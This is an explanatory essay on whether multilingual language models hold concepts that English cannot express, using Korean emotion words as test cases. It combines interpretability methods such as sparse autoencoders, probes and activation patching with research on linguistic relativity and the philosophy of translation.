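# Do language models have concepts that English cannot express?

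## The claim and the parts of a language model it concerns

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one piece at a time, and many can write in dozens of languages. Some people hold that a model working in Korean, Arabic or Sanskrit can use concepts that it lacks, or cannot state, in English. The idea extends to machines an older debate about linguistic relativity, the view that language influences how people think.

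The Korean adjective 답답하다 (*taptaphada*) describes the discomfort and dissatisfaction a person feels when someone else's behaviour, or the situation, stands in the way of what they expect. In *EVOKE*, Jung, Shin and Bergen (2026) found no single English word or set phrase for it. They assembled 1,427 Korean and 1,399 English emotion words, and two bilingual speakers looked for one-word equivalents in each direction. The speakers found none for 51 of the Korean words and 55 of the English ones, including "dismay", so the gaps are about equally common in both directions. A phrase can fill some of these gaps, as one does in Korean for "moody". Two better-known Korean examples are *jeong*, a lasting affection that grows out of closeness, and *han*, a long-held mixture of grief, resentment and anger.

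Suppose a model was trained on plenty of Korean and English text, including many Korean sentences that use *taptaphada* and English passages about people in exactly that predicament. For the Korean word, the model may have a concept that only Korean text evokes, the same concept that the English passages evoke, or only a concept roughly similar to "frustrated".

### The claim as four premises

Put as an argument, the claim needs all of the following:

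1. Some languages have words or distinctions that English lacks.
2. A model trained on those languages forms an internal representation for them.
3. That representation is not the one that English text evokes.
4. No English description captures it.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The first is about languages, not models, and the counts in *EVOKE* are enough to decide whether it is true for Korean emotion words.

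The second is less certain than it looks, because exposure to a word does not guarantee a usable concept. In *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 Korean dialogues around *jeong* and *han* and asked five models to pick the matching emotion from a list of 34. Even when given descriptions of the two emotions, the models recognised them at most 17.7% of the time. The models date from 2024 and four of the five are small, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. A model that picks the wrong label may still have something inside it that corresponds to *han* but did not affect the answer.

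Premise 3 fails if an English account of the predicament produces the same internal state as the Korean word. It can also fail if training on Korean changes how a model handles English. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that bilingual models arrange English concepts differently from matched English-only models, so a model may use some of what it learned from Korean even when the prompt and the answer are both in English.

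As for premise 4, the second paragraph above glosses *taptaphada* in one English sentence. People often do this. In the University of Kansas' *Researcher examines the ties between language and emotion*, Hoemann, who kept a database of "untranslatable" emotion words for years, points out that a speaker can describe a situation and ask whether the listener has ever felt like that, and that a single word mainly makes the exchange more efficient. Whether a gloss leaves something out depends on what "express" means. But someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth is left with the modest view that Korean gives the model a shorter way to express a concept that English can express in more words.

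Premise 4 could also be true in a way that doesn't support the claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and allows that some concepts inside a network may have no natural human description. Neither English nor Korean could express such a concept.

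### From text to the next word

To test premises 2 and 3, researchers have to look at what a model computes. A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into pieces called tokens, which the model takes as input. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in another language may be split into several. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) built a tokenizer from equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, but it still frequently split Arabic words into small pieces. The first few layers of their models then had to combine the pieces into words before the models could do much with the meaning. A model can therefore do worse in a language for reasons unrelated to the model's concepts.

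The model looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer contains two components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block (MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their results to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector *h* after layer *n* is:

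*h*(*n*) = *h*(*n* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and it is the model's representation of that piece of text at that layer. It depends on the surrounding sentence. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text, but after a few layers its vector differs between a passage about rivers and one about loans. A word of several tokens has several vectors, which researchers commonly average. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) does this to compare Korean words that lack an English equivalent with words that have one.

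After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Korean fragments and English words are in the same vocabulary and get their probabilities from the same list of scores, with no separate output stage for each language.

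A language model uses the same weights for all languages. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what every layer does. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or share a common core. The design does not divide the model by language, but training could still produce such a division. Researchers have mostly reported language-specific features in the first and last layers, according to the review of earlier work in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026). It is an empirical question whether the layers in between keep concepts in a separate store for each language, in one store fitted to English, or in one store that holds more than English can express.

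Language models usually train on more English than any other language. Lee and colleagues put the English share of the training text of Llama 3, a widely used model from Meta, at over 95%. If a model forms its concepts mostly from English text, it may represent *taptaphada* with the closest English concept. The share of English varies a good deal between models, though, and researchers can set it. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models with 90% English, others with as little as 20%, and one with none, so that they could separate the effect of English from the effect of having many languages in one network.

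### Methods for looking inside

The raw numbers are very hard to interpret, partly because a single unit in the network (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are units or, more often, directions in the space of vectors that become active for one recognisable kind of content, such as smallness or the state of Texas. A Korean-specific concept, if a model has one, might be a feature that is active for *taptaphada* and for no English text.

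The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of features drawn from a very large dictionary, with only a few active at a time, and then rebuilds the original vector from them. In the basic version its training minimises:

(reconstruction error)² + *λ* × (sum of the feature activations)

A larger *λ* makes the tool use fewer active features. The tool isn't told which features to find. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. If an English label accurately describes what activates the feature, premise 4 is false for that feature. A poor label may be the fault of the labeller rather than of English. Barez and colleagues also advise treating the result as one workable decomposition among several. *Taptaphada* might have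 its own feature in one dictionary and be represented by a combination of more general features in another.

A transcoder uses a few active features to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences the next. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute directly to all later layers. These tools give a simplified copy of the model, which can be rough. Barez and colleagues report a test on an 18-layer model in which the transcoder's output fully replaced the feed-forward blocks. The copy's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half the prompts.

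The logit lens is simpler. It applies the final unembedding step directly to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens score highest. The result can mislead because middle layers may organise information differently from the last one. The lens can also return only tokens in the model's vocabulary. If a model has a distinct concept for *taptaphada*, a word likely to span several tokens, the lens has no single token for it and will show the nearest ones instead, some of which may well be English.

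A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers train it on vectors from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, so that it learns to tell the two groups apart. If the probe is accurate, they can read the property off the vectors. But the probe may have learned something else. For example, a probe for *taptaphada* trained on Korean sentences containing the word could succeed by detecting fragments of the word. One standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and compare its accuracy on the real and random tasks.

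The remaining two methods change the model's computation while it runs. In activation patching, researchers copy a representation from one run into another to see how the output changes. Anthropic did something close to this with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the representation, or subtract one, to push the output in some direction. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude was completing a rhyming couplet with "rabbit" as the planned final word. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" concept, the line ended in "habit", and when they injected "green", it ended in "green", although that broke the rhyme.

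### Information that is present and information the model uses

Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, used on their own, show that information is present in a representation. Patching and steering can show that the information affects what the model does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat these as two levels of evidence, with association the weaker and intervention the stronger. They argue that researchers often collect evidence of association but word their conclusions as if they had evidence from interventions.

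The mismatch between what probes can read and what a model uses goes in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the answer, because the information was left over from earlier steps. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. These were vision models, but the problem is not specific to images.

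Saying that a model "draws on" a Korean concept means that the model uses it. A probe that detects *taptaphada* in the middle layers would support premise 2, but it would not show that the concept ever affects an answer. Researchers can test for this by deleting the direction that the probe found and checking whether the model's replies to Korean prompts get worse. If they do, the information mattered. If they do not, the model may hold the same information in a second place, as Barez and colleagues caution. Even a clear effect is established only for the prompts tested, and the model may also hold the concept elsewhere.

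Patching also allows a more direct test of premise 4. Researchers could take the representation of *taptaphada* from a Korean sentence, insert it at a blank position in an English prompt, and let the model continue. Barez and colleagues describe a similar method, Patchscopes, which prompts the model to put the inserted vector into words. A muddled continuation would prove little, because the model never trained on such transplants and they can degrade its output. If the continuation described the right predicament, it would show that the representation carries the meaning and that the model can act on it. But it would also be an English description of the concept, so it would count against premise 4.

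## What "English cannot express" can mean

Premise 4 holds that no English description captures the concept. People who call a word untranslatable usually mean something weaker, and there are at least five things they could mean:

1. English has no single word for it. German *Schadenfreude* is pleasure at someone else's misfortune, and Japanese *komorebi* is sunlight that filters through leaves.
2. English speakers can leave out something that speakers of another language have to mark. A Turkish speaker who reports a past event normally chooses between one verb ending for what they witnessed and another for what they heard about or inferred. An English speaker can add "apparently", or not bother.
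3. English has no short description of it. Sanskrit *dharma* takes in law, duty, right conduct, religious merit and the order of the world, and the emphasis shifts from text to text. A fair account takes pages.
4. The nearest English expression has different associations or a different emotional weight. German *Brot* and English "bread" name the same food, but many Germans will picture a dark, dense loaf and many English people a sliced white one.
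5. No English text of any length conveys it.

The first four are common between any two languages, and some also occur between English speakers. Explaining "leg before wicket" to someone who has never watched cricket takes a while in English or any other language.

Readings 1, 3 and 5 are points on one scale, the number of words in the shortest English text that conveys the meaning to a competent reader. For *komorebi* the number is about five, for *dharma* it may be thousands, and on reading 5 no such text exists. Borrowing can reduce the number to one. English dictionaries now list *Schadenfreude*, but English speakers could understand malicious pleasure before they adopted the German word.

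Only reading 5 makes premise 4 true. It is also by far the hardest to establish, because a failed English description rules out only that description, and there is no limit to how many others someone could try.

Reading 4 does not seem to provide a second argument for premise 4, because English can describe a word's emotional weight without making the reader feel it. For example, English can state that a word is painful to those who grew up with it, and explain why. If "express" means "produce the same feeling in the reader", then English often fails between English speakers too, since "Thanksgiving" evokes little feeling in most people in Leeds.

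### Strong and weak linguistic relativity

According to the strong form of linguistic relativity, a person's language limits what they can think. If that were true, Korean speakers might have thoughts that English speakers can't have and that no English description could convey. According to the weak form, language affects what people notice, remember or do quickly, which is compatible with perfect translation.

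The best-known case for linguistic relativity comes from Benjamin Lee Whorf, a fire-prevention engineer who studied Native American languages. In a paper written in 1936 and published after his death, Whorf wrote that Hopi, a language of Arizona, has no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to what English speakers call time. Most of his information came from a single speaker in Manhattan. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki later spent four years doing research on the Hopi reservation, and in 1983 he published a book of about 600 pages on Hopi expressions for time. It opens with a Hopi sentence about someone waking a girl early the following day, at the hour when people pray to the sun.

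Many linguists thought this settled the question, but Whorf's defenders reply that he never denied that the Hopi have some concept of time. On their reading, he claimed that Hopi speakers do not treat time as a stretch of countable units, so they say "on the third day" where English speakers say "three days". (Malotki found that they do count days in some contexts, such as ceremonies.) Malotki's evidence shows that people can talk about time in Hopi, but neither his evidence nor Whorf's shows how Hopi speakers think about it, because both men studied the language without testing thought separately. Arguing that a difference in grammar produces a difference in thought is circular if the grammar is the only evidence for the difference in thought, so later researchers turned to experiments.

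Researchers have studied colour most often. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two matched the one on top. The squares stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember a colour, and there was always a right answer. When the shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the bottom two squares had different Russian names and 1,288 if they had the same name. English speakers showed no such difference. The Russian advantage disappeared when participants silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, but not when they held a visual pattern in mind. Winawer and colleagues inferred that Russian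 speakers were using the words while they looked, since a lasting change in their vision would have persisted while they rehearsed the digits.

Even at face value, this is an example of reading 2. The English speakers could sort the same blues into light and dark, and they put the boundary in nearly the same place as the Russian speakers. According to Winawer and colleagues, the Russian speakers differed in that they could not avoid making the distinction.

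The result may not hold up, either. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) used 40 trials per colour pair instead of the original four, and found no speed advantage at the boundary among 17 Russian speakers. They suspect that the original Russian group, which was slower overall, was especially slow on the darkest blues. Most of their Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states, which could have blurred the categories. They therefore ran a second experiment in Moscow with people who had learned English late or hardly at all. Those participants were faster across the boundary between light blue and green, but not across the boundary between the two blues.

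A recent study has weakened the evidence from brain recordings, which had looked better. An earlier experiment with Greek speakers, who also have two words for blue, reported a larger response about a fifth of a second after the shade of blue changed, before attention comes into play. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with Russian speakers. The response was no larger for the two blues than for light and dark green, which share a name, and in three experiments it varied with the colours' contrast with the background.

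Number words make a stronger case for relativity. Frank, Everett and colleagues (*Number as a cognitive technology*, 2008) worked with speakers of Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. They put out spools of thread one at a time and asked how many there were. As the set grew from one spool to ten, people used the word *hói* only for a single spool, so it looked like a word for "one". When the experimenters started with ten and took spools away, people used the same word for as many as six. Frank and colleagues concluded that Pirahã speakers have no way to express any exact quantity.

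Fourteen adults then had to put out as many balloons as there were spools. The participants got 54 of 56 trials right when the spools were lined up in front of them, but only 24 of 56 when the experimenters hid the spools behind a folder. The near-perfect score with visible spools shows that the participants understood that one balloon too many or too few is a mistake. In that sense they have the concept of one without a word for it, which counts against the strong form. They had trouble keeping an exact number in mind when they could no longer see the objects. Frank and colleagues compare number words to a technology such as writing, which people use to store and pass on information.

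They acknowledge that a person can do their matching task by putting one balloon next to each spool, without ever representing the total. Later evidence suggests that number words matter for representing the total. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose language has numbers beyond 40, though not all of them count that far. People who could count only to about 20 seemed to switch from exact matching to estimating once the quantity passed their own highest number. This is about as close as the human evidence comes to the strong form. But the people who estimated spoke the same language as the people who counted, and could learn the missing words.

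The same researchers also tested speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language for which an earlier description had listed only five to ten number words. They found twenty, and the speakers did about as well as Portuguese speakers on nonverbal number tasks. As with Hopi, the claim about what the language lacks was based on limited documentation.

### A test on text alone

In 2003 Lera Boroditsky and colleagues reported that German speakers, whose word for "key" is masculine, described keys as hard, heavy and jagged, while Spanish speakers, whose word is feminine, called them beautiful, elegant and fragile. Other researchers twice failed to reproduce the result. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, tested the weak form using only text, which makes the test especially relevant to language models. Kann reasoned that if grammatical gender affects how people see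 objects, it should also affect which words they write near the nouns for those objects.

Kann trained word embeddings on Wikipedia in nine languages, including Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. A word embedding is a fixed vector computed from the words that tend to occur around a word. Kann then used a classifier to predict from the vectors whether nouns for inanimate things were masculine or feminine. This is easy with ordinary text, because articles and adjectives change with the noun's gender, like the *la* in *la llave* ("the key"). So Kann also trained embeddings on text in which a program had replaced each word with its dictionary form, which removes those clues but keeps the choice of words.

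With the clues, the classifier did up to 30 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. When the words around the nouns were in their dictionary forms, it did not do significantly better than that in any of the nine languages. Kann also rotated the vectors so that a single coordinate carried as much of the gender information as possible. In Spanish, that coordinate's correlation with the nouns' true gender was about 0.85 with the clues and 0.07 without them.

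This null result counts against the weak form, at least for gender, but it is only one result, and it comes from encyclopedia articles, which rarely describe people's impressions of objects such as keys. Adina Williams and colleagues later used a different statistical measure and found a slight link between the gender of nouns for inanimate things and the adjectives and verbs used with them. If there is an effect, it is probably small.

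A model trained on text can learn only those differences between speakers that affect what they write. If Spanish speakers pictured keys as delicate but this never affected their choice of words, the model could not learn it from Spanish text.

### Arguments about translation

Experiments on particular words cannot show whether translation always succeeds or must sometimes fail. Linguists and philosophers have argued about that question more directly.

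In the 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, Jakobson argued that languages differ mainly in what speakers must convey, not in what they may convey. His example is the English sentence "I hired a worker". To translate it accurately into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, which the English sentence leaves out. Translating from Russian into English doesn't pose this difficulty, because the translator has the information and can add a phrase to convey it, or omit it if it doesn't matter.

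Jakobson also held that interpreting any piece of language means translating it into other signs, in the same language or another. This suggests a way to test whether a word, say a Korean one, is inexpressible in English. Suppose a Korean dictionary defines the word. If English can express everything in the definition, it can express the word. A defender of reading 5 has to say that the definition contains another inexpressible word, which raises the same question again. Eventually the defender needs a basic Korean concept that Korean speakers cannot define and English speakers do not have.

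The linguist Anna Wierzbicka denies that there are any such concepts. She thinks that all languages share a few dozen basic meanings, such as "someone", "want", "feel", "bad" and "because", and that longer paraphrases built from these can capture culture-bound words. She objects to quick translations because, in her view, translating Russian *toska* as "melancholy" or "yearning" replaces a Russian category with an English one. A paraphrase of *taptaphada* in her style might be roughly "someone feels something bad because they want something to happen, it is not happening, someone else can do something about it and does not, and they themselves cannot do anything". A Korean speaker could point out what this misses, and someone could then improve it. The theory requires every language to have a way of expressing all of the basic meanings. "One" is on Wierzbicka's list, so if Frank and colleagues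 are right about Pirahã, either the list or the requirement has to change.

The philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed a more general principle, that any thought a person can have can be stated by some sentence of any natural language. He treated missing words as temporary gaps that speakers can fill. Pirahã is awkward for this principle as well, since it is hard to see which Pirahã sentence would state that there are exactly seventeen spools. Katz could reply that Pirahã speakers might coin number words, but then the principle is about what a language could become, not what it is. This distinction hardly matters for English, because its speakers constantly borrow and coin words, and an English text can define a new term and then use it. Pirahã also doesn't support premise 4, because English has the number words that Pirahã lacks. Katz's principle covers only the content of a thought, so tone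 and associations could still be lost.

In a 1974 essay, Donald Davidson argued against the idea that two groups could have conceptual schemes so different that neither could translate the other. He pointed out that Whorf, who thought Hopi and English were very far apart, used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson's main argument is that we can recognise noises as speech only if we can work out what many of them mean. If we could translate none of them, we would have no better evidence that they expressed alien concepts than that they weren't speech at all.

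Davidson treated partial failure of translation differently from total failure. To interpret speakers at all, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. If one of their sentences then makes no sense to us, they may have an unusual concept or just an unusual belief, and Davidson saw no sharp line between the two. So a language could have a few untranslatable words, but it would be hard to be sure that any particular word was one of them.

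Thomas Kuhn, whose account of scientific revolutions Davidson had criticized, answered that learning a language is not the same as translating it. A bilingual person could understand a word in one language and see that nothing in the other matches it. Kuhn's objection is the most important one for language models, because a model trained on Korean and English is in the same position as that bilingual person.

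### A meaning that nobody can explain

*Taptaphada* is too easy a test for reading 5, since a sentence or two of English can explain most of its meaning. A better test is *rasa*, a Sanskrit word whose own experts insist that explanation fails. It literally means "juice" or "taste", and Sanskrit writers on drama and poetry use it for the emotion that an audience savours in a work of art, as distinct from the same emotion in daily life. The ninth-century critic Ānandavardhana held that a poet can evoke a *rasa* only by suggesting it, not by naming it.

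Yet English speakers can follow that account, and it conveys much of what the word means. According to Ānandavardhana, a plain statement in Sanskrit would leave out the same part of the meaning, so the limit he described is not specific to English but a difference between what poems and plain statements can convey.

If someone can explain any other candidate word in English, then English can express its meaning and the example fails. If nobody can, an English speaker cannot tell whether the meaning is profound or trivial. Kuhn's bilingual might know, but could only report that something is missing. Such reports are some evidence if they can be checked. Suppose that bilinguals agreed, scene by scene, on where the word applies, and that English speakers who had studied a very long description still could not predict their answers. That would be decent evidence for reading 5, though the description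 might have been poor.

The best reply to the dilemma is that some meanings come only with experience or practice. A person blind from birth can learn a great deal about red from conversation, but most people would say that person still lacks something. *Jeong*, which grows out of closeness, might be similar. Bertrand Russell applied this kind of view to ordinary words and held that nobody can understand "cheese" without some acquaintance with cheese outside language. Jakobson disagreed, writing that people from a culture without cheese will understand the word if they learn that it means food made of pressed curds and know, if only from language, what curds are.

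If Russell was right, the barrier would separate people who have had the experience from people who have not, and would only loosely match the divisions between languages. An English speaker who had lived in Seoul for twenty years might understand *jeong* better than a Korean speaker who had lived in isolation.

For a system trained on text, the reply undermines the claim it is meant to defend. The model has never eaten cheese or grown close to anyone. If the meaning comes only with the experience, the model could not have learned it from Korean text, so it lacks the concept in Korean too. If words can convey the meaning, as Jakobson thought, it is unclear why only Korean words could. Many current models also train on images and sound, but a photograph of cheese looks the same whatever language the caption is in.

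One version of the reply still stands, because conversation is itself a practice and much text records it. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) argue in *Toward Cultural Interpretability* that people create meaning together as they talk, using conventions, wording and circumstances, and that chatbots have become surprisingly skilled at this. Their main example is a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and a Microsoft chatbot. When Roose asked for the chatbot's internal code name, it declined, apologised and gave a reason, as polite English speakers do when refusing to answer a question. A single conversation is weak evidence, and Jones and colleagues infer what the model represents from its replies without examining its internals. Still, a model that has processed millions of Korean exchanges could plausibly handle *jeong* correctly in cases that no dictionary entry covers,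 much as fluent speakers do.

A short English definition would not contain that skill. A very long English text might, if it described thousands of scenes and noted for each one whether a Korean speaker would use the word and how listeners would react. The model got much the same information from Korean. Some things would still be missing, such as the sound of the word, the puns and the choice of speech level, but those are facts about speaking Korean, and English can describe them too. Researchers could test this by training one model on the Korean exchanges and another on the English scenes, then checking whether the two agree about new cases.

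## What would count as a distinct internal concept

A model may use the Korean word *taptaphada* correctly without having an internal concept that corresponds to it. It could instead rely on a few general features and stock phrases from its training text. Researchers looking for a Korean concept in a model therefore need to decide beforehand what would count as one.

Philosophers have long asked what makes a state of the brain represent something, and two of them have adapted the answers to language models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that a pattern of activity carry information about some property of the text, that the model use this information for its task, and that the pattern could be wrong about a particular text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also asks whether the information supports behaviour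 that survives small changes in circumstances. Neither offers a definition of a concept, but their conditions suggest three tests for one:

1. The representation is active when the meaning is present, including in texts that do not contain the word.
2. It differs clearly from the representations of related meanings, such as ordinary frustration or impatience.
3. Changing it changes what the model does, in a way that fits the meaning.

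A combination of general features could pass these tests too.

The information in the first two tests can be measured. Yetman uses mutual information, *I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Suppose 100 of 200 passages describe the *taptaphada* predicament. The uncertainty about whether a given passage does so is one bit. A feature that is active for exactly those 100 passages removes all the uncertainty, so it carries one bit. A feature for frustration in general also carries one bit if the other 100 passages are about trains and recipes. But if they are about kinds of frustration that Korean speakers would not call *taptaphada*, the general feature is active for all 200 passages and carries zero bits. Mutual information therefore distinguishes the two features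 only if the comparison passages include other kinds of frustration.

For the third test, a change in the output proves little by itself, because almost any large change to a vector alters the output, often turning it into nonsense. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which someone could use to soak up spilled milk without using its information about the streets, as they would when finding their way. If researchers add the supposed *taptaphada* direction while a model is writing a story about two sisters, the story should move towards one sister waiting helplessly for the other to act, not just towards gloom or Korean.

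Mistakes are useful too. Suppose the feature is active for a passage about a man who is merely bored, and the model calls him *taptaphada*. If the model stops making this mistake when researchers switch the feature off, that is better evidence than a dozen correct answers, which the model could have reached in other ways.

### Four things that can look like a Korean concept

A language marker is active on nearly all text in its language, whatever the subject, so testing a feature on unrelated text, such as a Korean bus timetable, can reveal that it is a marker. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, a few late-layer features are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language, and swapping them for another language's features pushes the output towards that language. A marker can therefore have a large causal effect without representing any particular idea.

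A feature for a particular spelling or word is active when certain characters appear. *Taptaphada* is a convenient test case because Korean speakers also use it to describe a stuffy room. A feature for the word would be active in both uses, while a feature for the emotion would be active only in the emotional one. The emotion feature should also be active for Korean passages that describe the predicament without using the word.

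A feature for a word's letters is easy to confuse with a feature for its meaning. Harrasse and colleagues report features that connect the Arabic word *qalb* ("heart") with an older sense, "change" or "transformation", and they take this as a sign that the model recovers deep etymological relations. But the two senses share their root letters, so a feature for the letters could make the same connection. Testing *fu'ād*, another Arabic word for the heart, would be more informative because it has a different root.

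Facts about a culture can also be mistaken for concepts specific to its language. Anyone can say in English that Koreans eat rice-cake soup at New Year, but texts that mention it are disproportionately in Korean. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to one of six cultures and then removed those that were also specific to the culture's language. On average, 56.7% remained. The separation is probably incomplete because at least some of the texts about a culture are in its own language, such as the German *Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben* ("family is important in my life"). Comparing English texts about Germany with German texts about Iran would separate culture from language more clearly.

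The hardest case is a concept that a model learned mostly from one language but can activate from any language it knows. English-speaking judo players learn the throws by their Japanese names but can still recognise a throw from an English description. A model might likewise learn about *taptaphada* almost entirely from Korean text, yet use the same representation when someone describes the predicament in English. To test for this, researchers have to give the model an English description and see what becomes active, because counting the Korean sentences in the training data cannot rule it out.

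### Replacing the word with an explanation

Such an experiment uses two versions of a passage, one containing *taptaphada* and one with an English explanation in its place. Researchers then compare the model's representations of the two versions and its answers to questions about the passage. Jung and colleagues count a concept as a lexical gap if the other language has no single word for it, even when speakers can express it by combining words, so an explanation may still be possible.

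The experiment needs a control, because replacing any word with a dozen others changes the representation somewhat. Researchers should also replace words that do have an English equivalent, such as the Korean word for "sad", with explanations of similar length.

Three hypotheses about how models store concepts make different predictions. The "separate stores" hypothesis is that a model keeps different concepts for different languages. The "shared but English-shaped" hypothesis is that all languages use one set of concepts, fitted mainly to English. The "shared and wider than English" hypothesis is that all languages use one set, which includes some concepts English has no word for.

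| Hypothesis | Active for *taptaphada* | Active for the English explanation | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Korean features | Different, English features | Large for all words |
| Shared but English-shaped | Features for the nearest English concepts, such as frustration | Those features, plus others for the details in the explanation | Larger for words without an English equivalent |
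| Shared and wider than English | A specific representation of the predicament | The same representation | Small for all words |

If the second hypothesis is right, a model may represent the meaning more fully when given the explanation than when given the word. A model that reduces *taptaphada* to frustration leaves out the part about someone or something standing in the way, which the explanation states directly.

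The swap might also make little difference for most words, while *taptaphada* activates something that no English explanation does. The model would then have a shared store with a few Korean-only additions. This is probably what people who make the claim about Korean have in mind, and it would be good evidence for premise 3, that English text does not evoke the model's representation of the word. But researchers would first have to rule out a poor explanation. They would also have to look near the end of a long explanation, because its meaning is complete only there and an average over all its tokens could hide a match.

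None of the hypotheses makes premise 4 true. If the third is right, an English explanation activates the concept, which contradicts premise 4. Even if the model has separate stores for Korean and English, an English explanation that leaves its Korean features inactive might be perfectly clear to a person. The failure would come from how training arranged the model rather than from a limit on what English can express.

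### A score for language-specific features

Dictionaries of features can have hundreds of thousands of entries or more, too many to test one by one in this way. Researchers therefore often screen them with a score based on entropy. They count how often a feature is active in each language, and convert the counts into shares *p* that add up to 1. The score is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the languages. Dividing *H* by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, gives a value between 0 (active in one language only) and 1 (equally active in all).

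If a feature is equally active in five languages, each language's share is 0.2 and contributes −0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.322. The five contributions add up to 1.609, which is ln 5, and dividing by ln 5 gives a normalised score of 1. If one language instead has 96% of the activity and the other four have 1% each, the large share contributes 0.039 and each small one 0.046, for a total of 0.223. Dividing by 1.609 gives about 0.14, and most researchers would call the feature language-specific.

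The score measures how a feature's activity is spread across languages, but it cannot show whether the feature represents a language-bound concept. Suppose a model has a feature for the Korean emotion *taptaphada*, with 60% of its activity in Korean and 10% in each of four other languages, where people have written essays about the emotion. Its score is 0.76, so it looks multilingual, although the idea is still Korean. A feature for the Korean ending *-reul*, which marks the object of a verb, is active only in Korean and scores 0, but it does not represent an idea that English speakers lack, because they mark the object by word order.

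The score also depends on which texts are sampled. If no English text in the sample describes the predicament, a feature for it will not activate on English and will look purely Korean. Harrasse and colleagues computed one version of their score from 600,000 text sequences balanced across the languages, but each sequence was only 16 tokens long, which leaves very little room to explain *taptaphada*.

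Additional filters can exclude rare concepts. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 language-specific features among about two million in a small Llama model. They wanted features that mark a language reliably, so they considered only those that were active on more than 10% of the tokens, and in at least 98% of the examples, in some language. A feature for a single emotion could not have met these thresholds, so its absence from their list is not evidence that the model lacks it.

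### Features without a good English label

A researcher who finds a feature that is active mostly in Korean text still has to work out what it responds to. Usually another language model writes a label for the feature in English, and a further model can check the label by using it to guess which new texts activate the feature. Andrylie and colleagues report that these guesses had a median accuracy of 0.75 for their language-specific features, where chance would give 0.5. On average, 85% of the texts or words the checking model picked did activate the feature, but it picked only 64% of all those that did, so the labels were roughly right but left out a good deal.

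An older study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), had more discouraging results. It examined explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and in interventions the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

A feature that no English label fits is not necessarily a concept English lacks, because it may respond to many distinct things. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) listed both possibilities for neurons that resisted explanation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which gives each feature several descriptions instead of one, found that individual features also cover a highly diverse set of concepts.

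The feature may also be an artefact of the tool. Andrylie and colleagues used some sparse autoencoders that were trained mainly on English text. Because their training included few Korean examples, these autoencoders may represent Korean text with odd combinations of features that have no clear meaning.

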